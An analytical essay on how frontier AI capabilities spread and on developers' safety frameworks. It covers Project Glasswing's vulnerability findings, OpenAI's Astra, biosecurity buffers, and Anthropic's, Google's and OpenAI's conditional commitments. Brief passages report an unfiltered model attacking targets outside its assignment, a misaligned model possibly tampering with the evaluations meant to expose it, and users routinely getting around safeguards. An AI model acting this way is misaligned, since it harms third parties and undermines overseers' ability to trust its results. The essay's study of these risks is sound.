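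Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Because matching a given capability gets cheaper so quickly, she compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb took less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first track the large stocks and the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

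Her argument applies only to fixed capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Controls aimed at the frontier are more realistic. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organizations able to build the huge computing clusters that the most advanced models require.

The buffer is closely related to the diffusion lag, but it starts with a clear warning, which may come before or after the first model has the capability:

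adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Suppose, as in the earlier timetable, that the leader reaches a capability at month 12 and it becomes widely available at month 16, a diffusion lag of four months. If tests on weaker models had made the capability predictable by month 9, defenders would have seven months to prepare. If the leader kept quiet about it until month 14, they would have two. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release for a while and getting better at forecasting specific dangers.

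Defenders could use that time in several ways. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. For cyberattacks, Toner's suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI into defensive software before attackers have it, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Once the warning has come, defenders can do most of this without a laboratory's cooperation.

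Toner does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. She is also pessimistic about what happens if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil arrive within a few years, which is roughly the situation an acceleration threshold is supposed to warn about. She doesn't offer adaptation as an answer to AI systems escaping human control, because people have no comparable experience with that problem.

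### Who got Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

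The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organizations like these makes sense when access is scarce. But Anthropic had admitted about two hundred organizations, and it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

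### What defenders fixed

By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had told maintainers about 530 severe flaws, of which they had patched 75. The update was early, since the usual deadline for disclosing a flaw is 90 days after its discovery. But Anthropic also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

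Later counts cover different things and are easy to confuse. In October, Anthropic published results from a survey of its partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that only 33 organizations had supplied data and that over 9,300 patches had come out. In November, the security company VulnCheck published its own reading of Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

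| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Partners' verified flaws plus Anthropic's open-source findings, published in October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches |
| All findings in Anthropic's open-source ledger on 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the last figure widely quoted against the project. By itself, it implies that maintainers fixed 217 of the model's 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%. That is too harsh, because most of the findings were not yet public and many were unchecked candidates. The 217 fixes would be about 4% of the 5,500 open-source flaws in Anthropic's October count. VulnCheck's own search also found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger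 lists as fixed, so the ledger probably misses some repairs.

Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger grew by almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Over the same period, the number of duplicates, which are flaws that somebody else has also reported, rose from 2 to 1,670. Some of these may have been fixed without Anthropic's help. But if other researchers can find the same flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well.

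Some of the reports were also of little use. VulnCheck examined 34 reports about curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19, rated six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic put its rate of genuine findings above 90%, but it based that figure on checks by security firms and its own staff, and maintainers may use a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

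In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, which supports Anthropic on a related point. But this doesn't settle whether Mythos is better at finding flaws, because that is a different skill from carrying out an attack.

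### Why repairs take so long

Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, report it to the maintainers and design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic found that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Someone then has to persuade users to install the patch.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that could let a remote attacker take over a server without logging in. The main Linux project released a four-line fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, were still working on their own fixes on 31 October. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature open to the internet and saw that somebody was already scanning for them.

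In the same month, OpenAI ran an unreleased cyber model over the core of Linux. For about $1.2 million, it produced 948 working ways to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account. Over the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched more than 100 similar flaws. At about 100 repairs every ten days, contributors would need around three months to address all 948, assuming each needs its own repair and nobody finds any more.

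Companies that repair their own code are much faster because they don't need to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws. IBM and Red Hat have found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in common Java software, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). They also adapt each fix to the older versions that companies still run, which Red Hat considers the harder part. Users outside their programme must wait for the public release.

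The customary deadlines for publishing software flaws suit a slower pace of AI research. A finder normally publishes a flaw after 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. A patch on the last day could delay publication until 135 days after discovery, about four and a half months. That already exceeds the lower estimates of how far open-weight models lag. If faster research halved the lag while maintainers worked at the same speed, an attacker could often rediscover a flaw with a downloaded model before the finder was due to publish it.

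So far, criminals seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of only two of the 442 published flaws being used in attacks, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that Glasswing worked, because defenders may have repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them. The count isn't enough to tell which explanation is right while most attackers still lack a comparable model.

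### How long the buffer lasted

At least one other company reached similar capabilities within weeks, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also dates from April. By May, The Next Web reported, OpenAI was offering vetted security teams a special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through a programme called Daybreak. Defenders kept their head start only because both companies restricted access.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. Kimi K3, in July, fell well short of that class. By October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, about level with those from around March or April. Defenders would be unwise to count on many more months, although this estimate doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

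In October, Anthropic widened access by replacing Glasswing with three levels for vetted users (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the next adds authorized attacks for testing. The highest has the fewest restrictions and is for organizations that test systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members at this level. The expansion brings in more defenders, but the joint vetting gives the US government a say in which foreign power companies or banks can prepare properly.

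### OpenAI's approach with Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned the public about Astra on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, extended its monitoring to training and tests, and promised to let government agencies test the model.

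On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capability.

Anthropic had withheld an entire model, Mythos Preview. OpenAI instead released Astra but withheld one of its abilities, so that other customers could benefit from the model without waiting for the world's software to become safer. This approach relies on filters holding up against many users, some of whom will try to defeat them. If those users succeed, the buffer for that capability ends even though no competitor has caught up.

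Giving vetted defenders an unfiltered model has its own risks. According to The Next Web, AISI found that Astra without its filters carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital that used such a model to test its own network would need to stop it from attacking the hospital's suppliers, and many of the organizations that most need the help have few people who could do that.

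### Why biology needs a longer buffer

A programmer can fix software in an afternoon and send the fix to a million machines, but biological defences take longer because people have to test, manufacture and distribute physical products. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the first vaccine that December. Eleven months was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but it is still longer than most measured lags between closed and open-weight models.

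Defenders can't start on a specific vaccine until they know which pathogen they face, so they have to use the buffer for measures that would help against many pathogens. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Screening is close to a weakest-link problem, since an attacker can order from any company that doesn't check. The protection from a stockpile is closer to a sum, because each additional mask protects someone.

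According to Toner, the buffer for one biological danger had already begun in 2025. By then, OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out such help.

By July 2026 the position looked worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that models outperform PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that users can consistently get around the models' safeguards. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, so the time between wide access to a model and an actual attack may be longer than it would be with software, though nobody knows how much longer.

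More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the Singapore document, which added societal resilience as a fourth main area of AI safety research because efforts to prevent harm were proving insufficient. Its biological priorities include worldwide screening of DNA orders and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that users can't easily restore it. These are still research priorities, and governments would have to pay for much of the follow-up work.

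Bengio and colleagues say those governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may commit to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. Waiting is riskier in biology than in computer security, because a government can get software repaired within weeks of a warning but can't get a vaccine factory built that quickly.

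## What do developers' safety frameworks say about everyone else?

A developer may know that governments and defenders are badly prepared and still write a safety policy that covers only its own models. Anthropic's policy was largely like this until the company rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that the overall danger depends on many developers, so for society "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole."

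No company can take responsibility for the whole ecosystem, so Anthropic split its policy into two parts. One describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other describes what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but the company doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

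At the threshold for automated research, the company's plans fall well short of its recommendations. The table groups both by the danger they address.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Ambitious security research, and finding ways around its own safeguards better than outside bug hunters do | A strong argument that nobody, even with a leading state's backing, could cause a catastrophe much more easily by using or stealing the models |
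| Malicious staff | Logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour | A strong argument that the models would not significantly help even the chief executive or the most privileged engineers to cause a catastrophe |
| The models' own aims | Systematic alignment assessments | A strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
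| Poor judgement by the developer | Risk Reports, with at least one outside reviewer | Third parties that decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough |

Most of the plans describe activities rather than the results the recommendations call for, so a company can finish a security research project and still be vulnerable to theft. In October, Anthropic counted one such project as broadly achieved after building prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the restrictions would slow the work. It had not concentrated on the physical security these systems would also need. The project is useful preparation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights.

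The gap between what Anthropic expects to do and what it recommends to others appears only for the more dangerous capabilities. For models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to do everything it recommends to others. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced."

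Anthropic's recommendations about evidence are especially demanding. It wants developers to examine whether much of their key evidence is suspect, because by the time models automate research, they may also do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments. A model with bad aims could then tamper with the results that should expose it.

Even the more modest plans were unfinished when they were needed. On 19 October, Anthropic's roadmap still described automated research as plausible "as soon as early 2027" and said the company expected to have met most of its safety goals by then. The filing that declared the threshold met came 22 days later, before the 1 January 2027 target date for comprehensive logging. Anthropic had also just retired its main alignment goal in its existing form, after testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

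### Security against whom?

The level of security Anthropic recommends depends on how well the rest of the world governs AI. Anthropic wants developers to protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers that aren't part of "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers inside such a regime wouldn't need to guard their weights against one another, presumably because a competitor held to the same standards would handle a stolen model safely.

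Without such a regime, a developer has to treat every competitor and government as a possible thief. If all the American developers joined a credible regime, they could stop worrying about each other, but they could relax their security very little because Chinese intelligence would still be a threat. If the countries with the best hackers also joined, the strongest remaining attacker might be a criminal gang. Security at RAND's level 3 could then be enough for a model that would otherwise need level 4.

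This is sensible as far as it goes, but someone has to decide whether a regime is credible, and Anthropic doesn't define "credible". Governments spy even on countries they have treaties with, and nobody can enforce the White House accord that six large companies signed in September, so it would be rash for those companies to stop guarding against one another.

Anthropic's estimate that level 4 would probably be enough seems too low today. A model that automates AI research could easily become one of the highest-priority targets for state hacking agencies, and only level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority attacks. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

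### When Anthropic would have to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour determines what the company must do. In the table, a "dangerous model" is one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a dangerous model or is about to, and no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
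| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has a dangerous model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | One competitor has a significantly better measure, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

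To know that it is in the lead, Anthropic would need to know what its competitors are building in private. It has to show that none of them will catch up soon, even though they have strong reasons to hide their progress, and it doesn't define "soon". A competitor's secrecy can therefore release Anthropic from its commitment to wait. Ending a delay also takes less evidence than starting one. Anthropic has to delay only if there is "clear evidence" that nobody is close, but it can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

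Its November declaration probably satisfies the condition about its own models, but the condition about competitors looks much harder to satisfy. OpenAI already claims to have an automated research intern, and Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Knowing that all competitors are careful is harder still, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about each of them. Suppose four competitors are close, all four are careful, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about any one of them. If those chances are independent, it has only a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of getting strong evidence about all four. The commitment doesn't apply if even one close competitor is careless or discloses too little. If xAI came close, Anthropic would need strong evidence that xAI was careful, and Elon Musk has said the company has no safety department.

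The commitment to copy better safeguards is the easiest to apply because it requires evidence about only one competitor. Anthropic would still need to know roughly what the safeguard cost and how well it worked. Companies publish research on blocking dangerous requests more readily than details of how they protect their weights, so this commitment will probably improve blocking more than weight security.

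These situations don't include a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case, although it writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Such a race is probably the most dangerous case, and the one where Anthropic thinks stopping unilaterally would achieve least.

The company admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could help by confirming that a competitor was careful without revealing how it trained its models. But thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

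None of the three situations involves governments or defenders. Anthropic's commitment would still depend on its competitors even if hospitals had repaired none of their software. Defenders' readiness would matter only indirectly, if Anthropic used it to argue that an attack with its models would fail.

### The promise Anthropic gave up

The previous version of the policy, from May 2025, was much simpler. Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 version as "implicitly" requiring a temporary pause in training if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

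Anthropic's promise was always conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, points to a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund argue in the commentary that the rewrite changed the default from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if others were careless, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

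The starting point matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, it was still bound by its promise in that situation, but under the new one it is free to continue. This is a bigger change than it sounds because Anthropic expects not to know in many cases.

The rewrite also removed a specific duty that applied at an earlier stage of automation. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to produce a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic now instead recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" once models reach a higher threshold. As Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic didn't weaken the safeguards it already had in place.

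### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models came close to some thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

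Its two further reasons are that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, gives his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks that to protect the weights from state-backed thieves in time, Anthropic would have had to pause, possibly for years, or work so cautiously that the effect was similar. Staff found these goals so remote that they no longer gave much direction. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, where a person will probably run faster trying to beat their own record than trying to beat the world record.

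He also believes the old promise made risk assessment less honest. If Anthropic had declared that its models had crossed the more dangerous thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

Events since then give this argument some support. In November, Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met before it had observed a doubling. Under the old policy, it would have had a strong financial reason not to do so. But a declaration is easier to make when it has smaller consequences for the company. A policy that produces honest warnings is better than one that produces false reassurance, as long as someone acts on the warnings.

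Karnofsky and the official policy disagree about how far promises between companies can help. Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful but no developer wants to be careful alone. Conditional promises can solve this problem by letting each company agree to be careful if the others are. But Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If they would race ahead even when everyone else had agreed to stop, only a law could give them a reason to behave differently.

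### What the critics say

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that the company always had the right to revise its policy, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for having made the promise look firmer than it was. That answers the charge that the revision broke the rules. It doesn't help someone who took a job or supported the company because of the impression it gave.

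Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a convincing sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. They say a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead wouldn't get the same reaction. But Karnofsky thinks that while the evidence is unclear, most people would see a pause as crying wolf. He doesn't rule out that stopping alone to sound the alarm could someday be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

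Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei described the six-week training delay as a precaution, and none of the three situations in the appendix seems to have required it. The company can evidently slow down without a binding promise, but choosing a six-week delay is much easier than committing to stop until safeguards are ready, however long that takes.

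Anthropic could also have promised more than it did. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a requirement that its board approve the release of models above a certain capability. The collective action problem doesn't explain why these promises are missing, since they would be a small burden even if no competitor copied them.

Williams and Freund add that if that problem is the main obstacle, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic has since done more of this. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer sufficient and that governments needed a larger role. The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on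 AI research and development. A small company with an excellent open-weight model would fall outside those rules. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as training becomes cheaper.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thinks Anthropic can improve the industry by example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

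thezvi replies that competitors can copy Anthropic's safety practices and its haste at the same time. A company could also set a good example from second place, as Amodei partly accepts. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included every relevant developer. That is a good question, because the answer would show whether other developers' behaviour is really what stops Anthropic from pausing. Amodei also objects to a pause because AI has great benefits and he believes it can be made safe, and those objections would remain even if everyone else agreed to stop.

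### Google and OpenAI

Google is more explicit than Anthropic about the limits of acting alone. It calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and says that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It presents its security levels as minimum standards for the whole field. Google recommends security level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of an AI research team, but adds that the entire field must adopt it.

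This treats security as only as good as that of the least secure developer, which understates its value while one company is alone in the lead. Good security at that company would keep the capability from spreading until a competitor built its own.

Google also considers how well other people could cope with a stolen model. For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends only an enhanced level 2, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft. It gives a similar reason for models that can manipulate people. Google accepts weaker security in both cases partly because it expects society to adapt, but it doesn't propose to check whether society has. The slow repairs to open-source software during Project Glasswing suggest that Google's expectation about cyberattacks is optimistic.

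Google expects AI to speed up research through several models built into a company's way of working, so someone who stole the weights alone would gain less. Google uses this to argue against the most expensive security for models that speed up research. If Google is right, the need for this integration would further slow the spread of automated research.

Google aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This commitment covers only risks Google hasn't mitigated, but a government that needed years to prepare for much faster research would have to hear about it earlier, while Google's safeguards were still working.

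OpenAI's current framework is closer to Anthropic's old promise, since its halt at the Critical level applies whether or not competitors stop too. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes an exception that applies if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Otherwise, the framework mentions outsiders mainly as people to inform, with OpenAI promising to share what it learns so that society can make "well-informed choices" about new risks.

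This may change in the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told Axios and other outlets that the company felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet, so it's unclear whether this concern will affect what the company requires of itself.

In May, OpenAI published a second document to show how its practices meet Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic similarly keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework it wrote for California. thezvi worries that developers will write one document for the law and take another seriously. Regulators who read only the legal document could miss any promises in the voluntary policy that depend on what competitors do.

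Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and many used it as a model. They fear that some of these companies will copy Anthropic's weaker promises without adopting the Risk Reports and public safety goals that came with them.

### Measuring one company to protect everyone

When Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in 2024, it worried that progress could outpace "our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks", apparently meaning Anthropic's own ability. It now worries about threats to international security and disruptions to the global balance of power, yet its two tests still mainly concern what happens inside Anthropic. The company has judged even the general pace of AI progress mostly from the performance of its own models and the work of its staff.

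Anthropic's evaluations also don't cover all the fields in which the harms it is concerned about could arise. For now, they concentrate on AI research, where models are already strong and progress is easier to measure. Even if AI research is a good proxy for fields such as weapons development, models' success in it is weak evidence about when a particular government would see a rival's progress as a threat.

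Google likewise asks whether a model can automate the work of a Google team. It says it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research, so its own experience should show what the models can do. That is reasonable for a leading company, but Google's experience would be misleading if a competitor had found a much better way to organize AI researchers and kept it secret.

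One company's research speed can be a poor guide to how much time everyone else has, but there are good reasons to measure it. Staff can count experiments and compare models, but they cannot run a test for international instability. Faster research should also come before the harms it causes, so detecting it can give people time to prepare.

Suppose that in the earlier timetable every developer moves at 1.5 times its old pace. The lag shrinks from four months to about 2.7, and defenders' exposure grows from five months to 6.3. If instead only the leader speeds up, and it doubles its pace, defenders are ready in time. A threshold set at a doubling of pace would be crossed only in the second case, even though defenders are better off in that case.

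Anthropic's recommended response has a similar gap. Its three strong arguments address risks from users and thieves, from malicious staff, and from the models' own behaviour. The argument about staff should also cover one political danger, that of a chief executive using the models to cause a catastrophe. But even if every developer could make all three arguments, research might still move too fast for governments to follow, and one country might still pull far ahead of the others.

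For new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, recommend ways to detect and respond to one, and share this work with policymakers. Its plans for the automated-research threshold include nothing equivalent for governments facing a sudden speedup. Anthropic's roadmap now includes a separate goal to publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided not to.

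## May a developer relax its safeguards because others are less careful?

Anthropic promises less than it recommends because it doubts that one careful company can do much about a danger that many companies create. Other developers have used similar reasoning to reserve the right to weaken a safeguard that a rival lacks. The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to everyone else's, and it has four premises:

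- Other developers' models already pose a serious risk, or soon will.
- One developer's restraint would remove little of that risk, because the other models would still exist.
- Restraint costs the developer money and time, which leaves it with less influence over rivals and lawmakers and less ability to do safety research on the strongest models.
- That influence and research would reduce the risk by more than the restraint does.

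If all of this is true, a developer makes the world safer by continuing to compete, even with weaker safeguards than it thinks everyone should have.

In the earlier example, the leader had a 1% risk of failure and each of its four rivals had a 5% risk. Removing the leader's risk lowered the chance of at least one failure only from 19.4% to 18.5%. If the leader stayed and persuaded each rival to cut its risk to 4.7%, the chance would fall to 18.3%, so slightly influencing its rivals could reduce the overall risk more than shutting down.

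Relaxing safeguards is much harder to justify than staying at the frontier, so an argument that justifies staying may not justify being less careful. If the leader dropped safeguards to keep up and its own risk rose to 5%, it would have to bring every rival's risk below about 3.8% just to make the world as safe as if it had shut down.

### OpenAI's conditions

Under the policy announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed and conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The policy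 covers AI self-improvement, among other areas, so if a rival were reckless, OpenAI could in principle set aside its promise to halt development at the Critical level.

Critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." He accused the companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting how dangerous it is. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that nothing it says about safety is fixed.

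OpenAI's conditions are stricter than the critics imply, and neither quotation mentions them. A company that kept to them couldn't simply copy its least careful rival. But OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk, and it would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it makes ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't attach the same conditions to those decisions.

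In 2026, OpenAI has mostly announced stricter safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was applying tougher safeguards than before as it scaled up the later stages of training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and accepts that its new requirements slow releases. These decisions show that a leading company can withstand some delay without first checking that its rivals are delaying too, though not that OpenAI could withstand stopping for years.

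### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic has become more willing to take competitors into account. Its original 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

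The 2026 policy doesn't contain strict safeguards for Anthropic to relax at the automated-research threshold, because the company only recommends those to the industry. The marginal-risk argument matters instead when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a dangerous model. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, its Risk Report must include:

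- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total risk.

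These requirements help prevent a company from using its rivals as an excuse. Publishing the comparison gives competitors a chance to correct it, and the section on advocacy would embarrass a company that had complained about its rivals but done nothing to get them regulated. However, Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high, and if it judges that the risk is not high, it doesn't have to explain any of this. It also decides whether the argument played a "major" role or a partial one, and only a major role requires the extra approval.

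### The August Risk Report

The August 2026 Risk Report covers both the risk Anthropic's models pose in themselves and the risk they add given that other developers' models exist, and thezvi praises it for this. Anthropic's policy requires it to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It rated the risks from automated research and from misalignment as "low", so it had little need to defend its models by pointing to competitors.

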